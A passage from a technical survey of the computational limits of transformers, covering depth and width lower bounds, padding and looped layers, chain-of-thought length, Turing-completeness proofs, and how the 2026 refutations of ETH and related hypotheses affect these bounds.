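where *s*ⱼ is the score of position *j* and *v*ⱼ the vector it passes on. The scores of the *f* entries depend on *f* and on the question, but not on *g*. So the whole table *f* reaches the last position as one vector (its part of the numerator) and one number (its part of the denominator). With *H* heads, vectors of *d*ᵥ numbers and *p* bits per number, this comes to *H*(*d*ᵥ + 1)*p* bits. If that is less than *n* log₂ *n*, then two different tables must make the same contribution. Choose a town on which the two tables disagree, and let *g* say that Ann was born there. The layer gives the same answer for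 both tables, and one of the answers is wrong.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives GPT-3's dimensions. Each layer has 96 heads, and each head outputs 128 numbers. Adding one number per head, as the theorem's bound does, and using 16 bits per number gives 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits. *n* log₂ *n* exceeds this when *n* is about 14,350. Two tables of that size take up at least 28,700 tokens, even at one token per entry, and GPT-3's context window held 2,048. No composition problem that fits in the window is therefore large enough for the theorem to apply to one of GPT-3's layers.

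Longer windows can hold tables too large for such a layer to carry. Two tables of 128,000 entries fit into a window of 256,000 tokens, and the second table alone contains 2.2 million bits, 11 times what the layer can carry. Errors increase gradually past the threshold, since a layer that can carry half of the table can still answer about half of the questions.

The theorem covers only one-layer transformers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and two are enough for this task. In the first layer, the last position attends to Ann's entry and retrieves the town. In the second, it attends to the town's entry and retrieves the country. Each step has to carry only the name of one item, which takes 14 bits for 16,000 towns. Adding one layer therefore cuts the required capacity from 200,000 bits to a few dozen.

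### Longer chains of lookups

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extended the result to more layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. They proved that, for any fixed *L*, a masked transformer with *L* layers needs vectors whose length grows as a power of the input length to compose functions *L* times, whereas *L* + 1 layers can do it with exponentially shorter vectors. The proof does not rely on any unproved hypothesis, which is unusual for networks with several layers of soft attention.

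The proof depends on the mask. Without it, every entry in a table can attend to the next table. The entry "Lyon is in France" can be combined with the entry for France in a table of continents to give "Lyon is in Europe". All the tables can merge with their neighbours in this way at once, so eight tables become four, then two, then one, and a chain of *L* lookups takes about log *L* layers. A mask stops an entry from attending to tables that come later in the prompt, so it blocks this merging if each table comes before the one it would have to attend to.

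Nobody has proved a similar limit without the mask. Doing so would be a breakthrough because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it would imply new lower bounds for fixed-depth circuits built from symmetric gates (gates whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1).

The multi-layer theorem gives only a weak lower bound at the depth of real models, because the exponent on the input length shrinks quickly as *L* grows. Even if the exponent were as large as 1/96 for a 96-layer network, an input of a million tokens would require a width of only 1.15. The theorem shows that adding depth can help more than adding width, but it sets no usable threshold for GPT-3 or similar models.

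### Tracking a million steps in 20 layers

Merging in pairs also avoids the conditional limit on tracking five objects through a sequence of rearrangements, which applies only if the number of layers is fixed. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that the number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of the sequence length, for any process that has a fixed, finite set of states and changes state at each step.

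Each position starts with the rearrangement written there. In the first layer, each position combines its rearrangement with the one immediately to its left, giving the effect of two steps. The second layer combines results two places apart, giving the effect of four steps, and the third combines results four places apart, giving the effect of eight. After *r* layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2ʳ steps, or of all the steps so far if there are fewer. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 layers are enough for a million steps.

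Each layer has little to do. Write a rearrangement as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in row *i* and column *j* if the object in place *i* moves to place *j*. Combining two such grids *P* and *Q* means finding, for every *i* and *k*, whether some *j* links them. One hidden unit can check one link, by computing

$$\max(0,\; P_{ij} + Q_{jk} - 1)$$

which is 1 if both entries are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 links to check. With extra units to clear away the old grids and absorb rounding errors, a few hundred are enough, and a GPT-3 layer has 49,152.

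Finding the right position also takes little space. If the position encoding stores the 20 binary digits of each position as plus or minus one, along with the digits of the positions it must consult, it uses about 420 of the 12,288 numbers in a GPT-3 vector. Each position's score is the sum of the products of corresponding digits. The right position scores 20, the 20 positions that differ from it in one digit score 18, and all others score lower. Multiplying the scores by 10 leaves all the wrong positions together with less than a ten-millionth of the weight.

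Wider layers reduce the depth further, but the required width grows exponentially. In this construction, combining *b* rearrangements at once requires a unit for every path through them, or 5^(*b*+1) units. For *b* = 5 that is 15,625, which still fits into GPT-3's layers, and a million steps then take nine layers instead of 20. With only two layers, *b* would have to be 1,000, and the layer would need 5¹⁰⁰¹ units.

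### How deep are current models?

In *Computational depth is all you need*, Vegesna and Dahal (2026) found from the research group Epoch AI's data that layer counts have hardly changed since GPT-3. Released language models still have about 100 layers, although parameters and training data grew by orders of magnitude over those six years. Vegesna and Dahal call for much deeper networks and report that their own small language models keep improving up to 128 layers at a fixed width. They also point out that many layers in a trained transformer contribute very little, so the layer count overstates how many useful steps a model takes.

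Even so, 100 layers are more than enough for 20 rounds of merging. If a model used four layers for each round, it would finish a million steps with 20 layers to spare, and each further round would double the length it can handle. The fixed-depth limit on permutation tracking is probably true, but at these sizes it does not stop a single pass from solving the task on any sequence a person would type. This does not show whether training finds the merging solution.

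*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives more general results for logarithmic depth. Transformers whose depth grows with log *n* can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. With enough blank padding tokens, they can also decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected. The method for graphs also uses doubling. After each round the network has identified which pairs of nodes are joined by a path up to twice as long as before, so 1,000 nodes take ten rounds. To extend the paths, it must test every possible midpoint for every pair, which for 1,000 nodes means a billion combinations, and the depth stays small only because the network tests them in parallel.

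### Problems without a known shortcut

Merging steps requires a short summary of what a stretch of them does. If the steps reorder five objects, there are only 120 possible summaries. For a machine with *q* states, the summary is a table of *q* entries, one for each state the machine might start in. A program with 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴ states, so the table for even two of its steps would have 18 billion billion entries. The steps then have to run one after another unless the program has some special structure.

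Complexity theorists have a class for problems that seem to behave like this, called P-complete. A problem is P-complete if ordinary programs can solve it in polynomial time and every other such problem can be translated into it by simple means. Examples are finding the output of a circuit from a list of its gates and the "if–then" satisfiability problem from the previous section. The circuit simulation from that section turns a transformer with log *n* layers into a threshold circuit of logarithmic depth. If some problem in P has no polynomial-size circuits of that kind, transformers of logarithmic depth and polynomial width cannot solve any P-complete problem. Most theorists believe that such a problem exists, but no one has proved it.

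In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed locking a message behind repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large *N*, and repeats this on the result a set number of times. The known way to skip ahead requires the prime factors of *N*, which the sender keeps secret. If a puzzle takes 1,000 squarings and each layer performs one, a 100-layer network will not finish.

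Proving that depth is necessary is difficult. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, proved it without any unproved hypothesis, but only for networks that output exact real numbers. Their networks are plain stacks of units that compute max(0, *z*), without attention. The input is *n* bits, each of which selects or omits a prime, and the network must output the product of the square roots of the selected primes. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, the input 101 selects 2 and 5, so the correct output is √10.

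A constant-width network can do this with one layer per bit, plus one more. For the lower bound, Krishnan and Mossel observe that every output is a sum over some of the paths through the network, with each path contributing a fixed amount. None of the 2ⁿ possible outputs is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so the network needs at least about 2ⁿ paths. A network of depth *d* and width *w* has about *w*ᵈ paths, so 1,000 bits at a width of 1,024 require roughly 100 layers.

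The argument fails if the network may round its output, because a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute any polynomial number of the output's digits. Krishnan and Mossel also explain why such a proof is out of reach for yes-or-no functions. Two units can imitate a threshold gate, since max(0, *z* + 1) − max(0, *z*) is 1 if the whole number *z* is at least 0 and 0 if it is not, so layers of these units can imitate a threshold circuit. A yes-or-no function that needed more and more layers at polynomial width as the input grows would therefore lie outside TC0, and nobody knows how to prove that for the natural candidates.

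### Sequences that no prompt can produce

A transformer's size limits which sequences it can output, as well as which problems it can solve. In 2026, *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers* defined a sequence as accessible if a given transformer produces it in response to at least one prompt. The paper proves that the maximum length of accessible sequences grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, and it gives an upper bound on the factor. Beyond a critical length, the share of sequences that are accessible falls exponentially.

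A simple count shows why some such limit must exist. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens always picks the most likely next token, each of the 50,000ᵏ prompts of *k* tokens leads to a single output. There are 50,000^(*k*+10) sequences of *k*+10 tokens, so prompts of *k* tokens can produce at most one in 50,000¹⁰ of them. The theorem is stronger because it ties the factor to the model's parameters, and it holds even with unlimited context and computing time, so more reasoning tokens do not remove the limit.

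The paper's experiments used cramming, which tries to pack a long text into a short prompt, on Pythia, Llama and Qwen models of several sizes. The results confirmed the linear growth and the exponential fall, and showed that the upper bound on the factor was tight.

This limit concerns how much information a prompt can carry. It rules out reciting a million random tokens from a short instruction, but not writing out the first million digits of π, because a short program can generate them. Most useful outputs resemble the digits of π more than random tokens.

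### What the October 2026 refutations changed

Many conditional results bound the time needed to solve a problem, and these translate into bounds on network size. Running a network takes about as many steps as it has operations, so a small network gives a fast algorithm if a simple program can write out its weights. Conversely, Chukhin (2026) recalls in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that any program running in time *T* can be turned into a circuit with about *T* log *T* gates, and a network can imitate a circuit. Assuming that a problem has no fast algorithm is therefore close to assuming that it has no small network.

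Several of these hypotheses were refuted within weeks. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three variables each, takes time exponential in the number of variables *n*. The strong version, SETH, held that for longer clauses no algorithm is substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm runs in time 2 to the power *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), up to a constant factor in the exponent, for any fixed clause length. That refutes both hypotheses. Earlier in October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two others, one about finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero (3SUM) and one about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of nodes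 in a graph (APSP).

A bound can still be true after the hypothesis it rests on is disproved. If ETH is false, so is a bound on 3-SAT itself, but a bound derived for another problem through a chain of reductions loses only its justification.

| Bound | Hypothesis behind it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth is not enough to track permutations | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Open, unaffected |
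| Logarithmic depth is not enough for P-complete problems | Some problem in P has no small threshold circuits of logarithmic depth | Open, unaffected |
| 3-SAT with *n* variables needs a network of size exponential in *n* | ETH | False; a slightly weaker bound may hold |
| Finding *k* mutually linked nodes among *n* needs a size of *n* to a power proportional to *k* | ETH | Lost this support; no algorithm is known to beat it |
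| 3SUM needs size about *n*² and APSP about *n*³ | The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses | False, by a small margin |
| Attention over *n* tokens takes about *n*² steps | SETH, or the orthogonal vectors conjecture | Lost the support of SETH; the conjecture is open |

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved another conditional depth bound, which does not depend on ETH. In their task, the network follows a chain of *k* pointers through its input. About log *k* layers are enough, and fewer are not enough if a conjecture about parallel computers is true. The conjecture is that many machines, each with limited memory, need logarithmically many rounds to tell one large ring of nodes from two rings half its size.

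The faster algorithms make no practical difference so far. When *n* is a million, the exponent in the new bound for 3-SAT is about 0.97*n*, even if the constant factor is 1. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, from the paper's own parameters, that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For 3SUM, the new exponent of 1.9992 saves about one per cent on a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors.

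Researchers quickly proposed weaker hypotheses. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggested that 3SUM might still need time *n*¹·⁵, at least until AI finds something faster. For satisfiability, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues returned in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture equivalent to the statement that 3-SAT takes longer than 2 to the power *n*¹⁻ᵉ for every constant *e* above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, and under it many of the old ETH bounds survive with a tiny loss in the exponent.

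### Attention and the orthogonal vectors conjecture

The bound on attention matters most for transformers, because it concerns how much computation long inputs require. Standard attention scores every pair of tokens, so doubling the context quadruples the work. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that no substantially faster method exists if SETH is true. SETH is false, so the bound now depends on a conjecture about an intermediate problem, orthogonal vectors. The problem is to decide, given two lists of *n* vectors made of zeros and ones, whether a vector from one list and a vector from the other have no 1 in the same place. For example, 1010 and 0100 qualify, but 1010 and 0110 do not. The conjecture is that for vectors whose length is a large enough multiple of log *n*, no algorithm solves the problem in time *n*¹·⁹⁹, or *n*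 to any other fixed power below 2.

One attention head can solve this problem. Each vector *a* in one list attends to all the vectors *b* in the other, with a score of −2 ln *n* for every shared 1, and to one reference token, with a score of −ln *n*. The head outputs the weight on the reference token. If some *b* shares no 1 with *a*, its score is 0, and the reference token gets a weight below 1/*n*. If every *b* shares at least one, their terms in the softmax denominator total at most 1/*n*, which is the reference token's term, so it gets a weight of at least one half. For *n* = 1,000, the output is either below 0.001 or at least 0.5, and even a rough approximation distinguishes the two. A method that computed attention in time *n*¹·⁹ would thus solve orthogonal vectors in about the same time.

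The scores in this reduction must grow with log *n*. Alman and Song (2023) showed in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* that if the numbers in the query and key vectors stay below roughly √(log *n*), an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time. The bound therefore applies to networks that focus sharply on particular tokens, but it does not rule out faster algorithms for those that spread their attention.

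In November 2026, Chukhin described the conjecture as open even for two lists, and the new satisfiability algorithms are not known to speed up the search. The old argument shows that a fast search through the lists would give a fast satisfiability algorithm, but it does not show the converse. It splits the variables of a formula into two halves and writes one vector for every assignment to each half. Each vector has one place per clause, which holds 0 if the assignment satisfies that clause and 1 if it does not. Two vectors, one from each list, then share no 1 exactly when their assignments together satisfy every clause. A formula with 20 variables gives two lists of 1,024 vectors.

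The conjecture keeps some support because the same translation works for clauses of any length, whereas the new algorithms cover only fixed lengths. Brunner and colleagues note that the corresponding hypothesis for clauses of unlimited length is still open. If it is true, no algorithm can solve orthogonal vectors in time *n*¹·⁹⁹ multiplied by a polynomial in the vectors' length, although this does not cover very short vectors. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a separate hypothesis about clauses of logarithmic length and derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from it.

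On the other side, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hypothesis that supported the case of longer vectors. It held that no algorithm is faster than exhaustive search at finding a group of nodes that are all linked to one another in a hypergraph, where each link joins three or more nodes instead of two. Fischer's algorithm, which ChatGPT found almost entirely by itself, is faster.

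Part of the conjecture has been proved without any hypothesis. Chukhin proved that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need at least *n*²⁻ᵉ gates for the two-list problem, for any constant *e* above zero, once the vectors are as long as some power of log *n*. For vectors of length just above log *n*, depth-three circuits need on the order of *n*² wires. Neither proof covers circuits with majority gates, the kind that match soft attention at logarithmic precision.

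## Proofs that extra steps of computation lift the limits

The limits described so far apply to a network that answers after one pass through its layers. Users can let a trained model compute for longer, even though they cannot add weights to it. The model can process extra blank tokens, run the same layers several times, or write tokens and read them back. For most of these methods, theorists have proved upper bounds and found constructions that match them, so they know fairly precisely how much each one adds.

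### Blank tokens

Each padding token, also called a pause token, gives the network one more vector to work with in every layer. All the padding tokens are present from the start, so the network still finishes in one parallel pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, used padding tokens to evaluate logical formulas. For example, suppose the formula is the rule "every *b* has an *a* somewhere before it" and the string is *bab*. The rule involves two positions, *i* for the *b* and *j* for the *a*, and the string has three positions, so the construction uses nine padding tokens, one for each pair (*i*, *j*). Token (3, 2) looks up positions 3 and 2 and is marked true because they hold a *b* and an earlier *a*. In the next layer, each token checks whether any token with the same *i* is true. Position 1 holds a *b*, but no token with *i* = 1 is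 true, so a further layer rejects the string.

To handle "for most positions", a token averages the truth values instead of looking for a single true one. Formulas with this quantifier define all of TC0. Transformers with logarithmic precision and polynomially many padding tokens therefore compute exactly TC0, at least with hard attention that averages over ties. The weights are the same at every input length, but the number of padding tokens grows quickly. A formula with three variables needs a billion of them for an input of 1,000 tokens.

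In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) reached the same class for soft attention with a different construction. They use one padding token for each gate and each wire of a circuit. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The wire tokens copy the values of earlier gates, and the gate tokens add them up. With a constant number of bits per number, these transformers compute exactly the functions in AC0. London and Kanade also proved that the padding tokens are necessary at constant precision, because without them circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate every such transformer, and AC0 contains functions that need larger circuits.

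A transformer given polynomially many blanks still cannot compute anything outside TC0, so the conditional limit on permutation tracking remains. Blanks do not add sequential steps, which the task seems to need.

### Repeated layers

A looped transformer gets extra steps of computation by running the same block of layers repeatedly, with no new weights. The number of repetitions depends on the input length, *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomial padding and about (log *n*)ᵈ repetitions, these networks compute exactly TCᵈ, the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth (log *n*)ᵈ can solve. For a million tokens, (log *n*)² is about 400.

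A number of repetitions proportional to log *n* is enough for permutation tracking, graph connectivity, formula evaluation, and deciding whether a fixed grammar generates a string. The proof uses the network as a general-purpose circuit evaluator. A padded transformer can rewrite any problem in TCᵈ as a question about a circuit's output, and the repetitions then evaluate that circuit level by level. If the number of repetitions can be any fixed power of log *n*, the networks compute the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. P-complete problems are outside NC unless NC equals P.

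### Chains of thought of different lengths

In a chain of thought, each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer. A 100-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore pass a computation through 100,000 layers in sequence. The model has to write the tokens one at a time, so it gains depth but loses the speed of parallel work.

A very short chain of thought adds almost no computational power. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that constant-precision transformers with a chain of about log *n* tokens still compute only functions in AC0. This is because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. With a two-symbol vocabulary and a 20-token chain, there are about a million chains, roughly one for each token in a million-token input. For each chain, a separate part of the circuit checks that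 every token is the one the transformer would have written. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. A larger vocabulary requires a larger circuit, but its size stays polynomial. With logarithmic precision, the same argument keeps short chains inside TC0.

A chain as long as the input is enough for permutation tracking. Suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE. Move *r* shifts every object one place to the right and brings the last one to the front, and move *s* swaps the first two. For the input *r s r r*, the model writes the order after each move:

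| Move | Order that the model writes |
|---|---|
| *r* | EABCD |
| *s* | AEBCD |
| *r* | DAEBC |
| *r* | CDAEB |

If the vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 possible orders, the chain has one token per move. To write the next token, the network needs the order it has just written and the next move, which it must find in the input. A small table in the position-wise network then gives the new order.

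Finding the next move is the difficult part, because attention computes averages rather than counts. After three moves, the count of 3 may appear as 3/7 at the seventh token, and a network that works at every length cannot store a separate rule for each denominator. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solved this with layer normalisation. If attention produces *x*/*i* and 1/*i* at position *i*, the network forms the vector (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*) and rescales it to length one. The denominator cancels, so a count of 3 becomes (0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224) at every position. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 if their counts are equal, and less if they differ.

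The difference can be very small. For counts of 3 and 4 the product is 0.997, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it is below 1 by only half a trillionth, which is too little to show up in a 32-bit number. The proof therefore uses hard attention that averages over ties, which finds the maximum however small the margin, and logarithmic precision with a fairly large constant factor. It also changes the standard layer slightly by letting each step normalise a chosen part of the vector instead of all of it. Under these assumptions, *n* + 1 tokens are enough for every regular language.

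Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on permutation tracking. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, the same as guessing among five objects. Networks that wrote out the running order did far better. In a control experiment, networks that had to predict the same running orders but could not read them back failed. So the improvement depended on the model being able to use each result as an input to the next step, not on the extra information in the training data.

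### Recovering a tape from its history

The same method can imitate any computer program. The usual model of a program is the Turing machine, which has a finite set of internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape of cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, then follows a fixed table to write a symbol, move the head one cell and enter a new state.

A transformer has nowhere to keep the tape, so it writes one token per step that records only the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. Suppose the tape starts blank, with the head at cell 0, and the first five steps are these:

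| Step | Cell (not in the token) | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | right |
| 2 | 1 | Y | right |
| 3 | 2 | Z | left |
| 4 | 1 | W | left |
| 5 | 0 | X | right |

At step 6 the network needs to know which symbol is under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it finds out:

1. It adds up the moves so far, counting right as 1 and left as −1. The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1.
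2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was at that cell. Steps 2 and 4 both qualify, and the later one is step 4.
3. It reads off the symbol that step 4 wrote, which is W.

One attention head averages the moves, and the normalisation method removes the denominator. Every earlier token has calculated its own cell in the same way, so a second head can look for one with the same cell and retrieve its symbol. An extra term in the score favours later tokens. If no earlier token matches, the cell is still blank. The position-wise network then uses the machine's table to produce the next token.

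A chain of *t* tokens can therefore carry out *t* steps of any Turing machine. Conversely, an ordinary program can simulate the transformer's whole run in about (*n* + *t*)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that transformers with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P, those that ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time. The table lists what each kind of extra computation adds for networks with a fixed number of layers.

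| Added at run time | Functions the network can compute | Attention and precision |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many blanks | Exactly AC0 | Soft, constant |
| Polynomially many blanks | Exactly TC0 | Soft or averaging hard, logarithmic |
| Blanks and about (log *n*)ᵈ repetitions | Exactly TCᵈ | Averaging hard, logarithmic |
| Chain of about log *n* tokens | Nothing beyond AC0 | Soft, constant |
| Chain of about log *n* tokens | Nothing beyond TC0 | Soft, logarithmic |
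| Chain of about *n* tokens | All regular languages, and whatever takes a Turing machine about *n* steps; nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps | Averaging hard, logarithmic |
| Chain of polynomial length | Exactly P | Averaging hard, logarithmic |
| Chain of unlimited length | Everything a computer can compute | Soft, logarithmic |

A chain of thought of polynomial length removes several of the single-pass limits, including those on permutation tracking, formula evaluation, "if–then" satisfiability and deciding whether a given grammar generates a string. It still cannot solve satisfiability of general formulas if P differs from NP. The single-pass limits on planning and the permanent are proved unconditionally, but with a polynomial chain they become conditional too, because nobody has proved that either problem is outside P.

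### How long the chain has to be

Long chains are slow and expensive to generate, so it matters how short they can be. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with unique hard attention needs a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to *N* to compute the parity of *N* bits. Writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on produces a chain of this length, so no other chain can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

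A head sees one position at a time, but this alone does not prove that it needs many steps to see every bit, because the choice of position can depend on all the bits at once. For example, a single head can tell whether a string contains a 0 by attending to a 0 if there is one. To limit this dependence, the proof fixes some of the input bits using random restrictions, the method behind the lower bounds for AC0. Every vector the network computes from the input then depends on at most *c* of the free bits, where *c* does not grow with the input. With *H* heads and *L* layers, each token of the chain therefore depends on at most *cHL* further bits.

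If *cHL* is 1,000 and the chain has 100 tokens, fixing 100,000 more bits determines the whole chain and the network's answer. If 500,000 bits of a million-bit input were free before this step, 400,000 are still free afterwards, but changing them can no longer affect the network's answer. Flipping any one of them changes the parity, so the network must be wrong on some input.

By the same argument, the network can recognise a regular language without any chain if the language is in AC0, and otherwise needs a chain that grows in proportion to the input. Amiri and colleagues also proved that multiplication, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another need chains at least proportional to the size of the problem. Their constructions use chains whose lengths are within logarithmic factors of these lower bounds.

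The proportion can be small, however. With the merging method from the previous section, ten layers combine 1,024 neighbouring bits, and a few more layers can add the result to a running total. A network with about 15 layers could find the parity of a million bits with a chain of about 1,000 tokens. The transformers that Amiri and colleagues trained fell far short of this. On strings of up to 500 bits, they succeeded only when the chain kept at least about one step in three. Replacing the steps with dots helped much less than real steps, even when there were more dots than input bits.

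None of these bounds applies to soft attention, which can compute parity without a chain of thought. Proving that soft attention with logarithmic precision and polynomially growing vectors needs even one written token to track permutations would separate TC0 from NC1.

### Turing-completeness with soft attention

A type of machine is Turing-complete if it can compute everything that Turing machines can. Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing-complete relied on hard attention, because soft attention has trouble picking out the one token that holds the right tape cell. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025, published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026) avoids this problem by using transformers that imitate counter machines, which have no tape. A counter machine has a few counters, and at each step it can add to or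 subtract from them and check whether they are zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can.

Counters suit soft attention because their values depend only on how often each kind of step has happened, not on the order. For example, a machine can decide whether a string contains an even number of *a*s by subtracting 2 from their count until it reaches zero. A transformer simulating this machine writes a token T for each subtraction, so the counter's value is the number of *a*s minus twice the number of Ts. With four *a*s, it writes T, T and then an accepting token. With five, the value goes 5, 3, 1, −1, and the transformer rejects the string because no rule applies to a negative value.

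Order matters in most inputs, and Jiang and colleagues proved that without position information these transformers cannot even recognise palindromes. They added relative position encodings, which adjust the attention score according to the positions of the two tokens. With these encodings, the network first writes blank symbols until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the input. For an input of 30 letters, the binary number needs 32 digits, so the text must exceed two billion tokens before the real computation starts. The theorem establishes what soft attention can compute in principle, but it gives no efficient method.

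The paper also proves that an idealised training procedure would find chains that work at every length. In the experiments, trained networks stayed accurate on inputs up to three times as long as any in training. Unlike a working model, the model in the proof multiplies its attention scores by log *n*, so its attention has to become sharper as the input grows.

### One model or a family of models

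Cui, Wei and He (2026) object to this kind of dependence on input length. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that most proofs of Turing-completeness do not describe any single deployed model. To imitate *t* steps on an input of *n* tokens, the constructions typically need a context window of *n* + *t* tokens, numerical precision that grows, or both. Real models have a fixed window and fixed precision. Cui and colleagues therefore regard these theorems as statements about a family of models, with a larger one for each longer input, which they compare to a family of circuits.

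The proofs differ in which resources they allow to grow. *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* comes closest to using a single model, proving that one finite transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. Its weights never change, but its other requirements do grow, according to slides for Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025). *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the precision low and instead lets the network become deeper and wider.

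| Proof | Bits per number | Size of the network | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) | Grows with log *t* | Fixed | Grows with *t* |
| Li and colleagues | Fixed | Vector length grows with log *t* | Grows with *t* log *t* |
| *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* | Grows with log *t* | Fixed | Grows with *t* log *t* |
| *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* | Fixed | Layers and vector length grow with log *t* | Grows with *t* |
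| Li and Wang | Fixed | Fixed | Grows with the memory the program uses |

Cui and colleagues are right by the standard definition, because a Turing-complete machine must handle inputs of every length, and a model with a fixed window and fixed precision cannot do this alone. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic on numbers of unlimited length. One practical cause is that common position encodings begin to repeat when rounding errors accumulate. But a laptop with fixed memory is not Turing-complete either, and it can still run programs.

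Li and Wang proved that a transformer with fixed weights, fixed precision and a context window of *s* tokens can solve exactly the problems that programs can solve with memory proportional to *s*. It can therefore run a program for far more steps than the window has tokens, as long as the program's working memory fits in the window.

When the text outgrows the window, another part of the system has to decide which tokens the model sees next. Cui and colleagues call this part the context manager and show that its design greatly affects what the whole system can compute. Many coding assistants summarise the older text and continue from the summary. Such a system's memory has to fit into the window, so it can recognise only regular languages. For example, it cannot recognise every palindrome or check every binary addition.

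The number of states is so large that this limit matters only for very long inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens can hold 50,000²⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ different texts, a number with 1.2 million digits. Recognizing palindromes becomes impossible only when half of the string no longer fits in the window, at around half a million tokens.

Another type of manager keeps the whole text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the tokens at the front, and the manager removes the first one and adds the model's new token to the end. This system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. It can do no more because each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never grows. If the model may add two tokens per step, the text can grow, and the system is Turing-complete. With a window of two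 tokens, a small lookup table could replace the transformer, so the system's power comes almost entirely from the queue.

### Fixed work per token

In a much-discussed paper, *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that no such arrangement helps. They start from the fact that a language model does the same amount of computation for every prompt of a given length, however hard the question. They measured this on a small Llama model, which always used 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on a 17-token prompt. In general, they estimate the computation as *N*²*d* operations for a prompt of *N* tokens and vectors of length *d*. If the prompt contains a task that takes more steps than this, they argue, the model cannot carry it out correctly. They extend the conclusion to agents built on such models, and to agents that check other agents' work.

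The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, which shows that programs with substantially more time can solve problems that faster programs cannot. This reasoning is sound for a single answer token, because a model that must reply "yes" or "no" at once can do only a fixed amount of computation, and some questions need more. But the proof applies the limit for one pass to the whole response. The 17-token measurement comes to about 6.4 billion operations per token, and the model does a similar amount of work for each further token, so a chain of 10,000 tokens adds about 64 trillion operations.

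Sikka and Sikka consider this reply and reject it for two reasons. The first is that a single reasoning step may itself be too hard for one pass. The Turing machine construction avoids this problem by dividing any computation into steps that each take a few lookups, so chains of polynomial length cover every problem in P, including tasks that take *n*³ or *n*¹⁰ steps. The second reason is that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many tasks. That is a fair point about particular products, but developers can raise the token budget, and the limit does not follow from the amount of work done per token.

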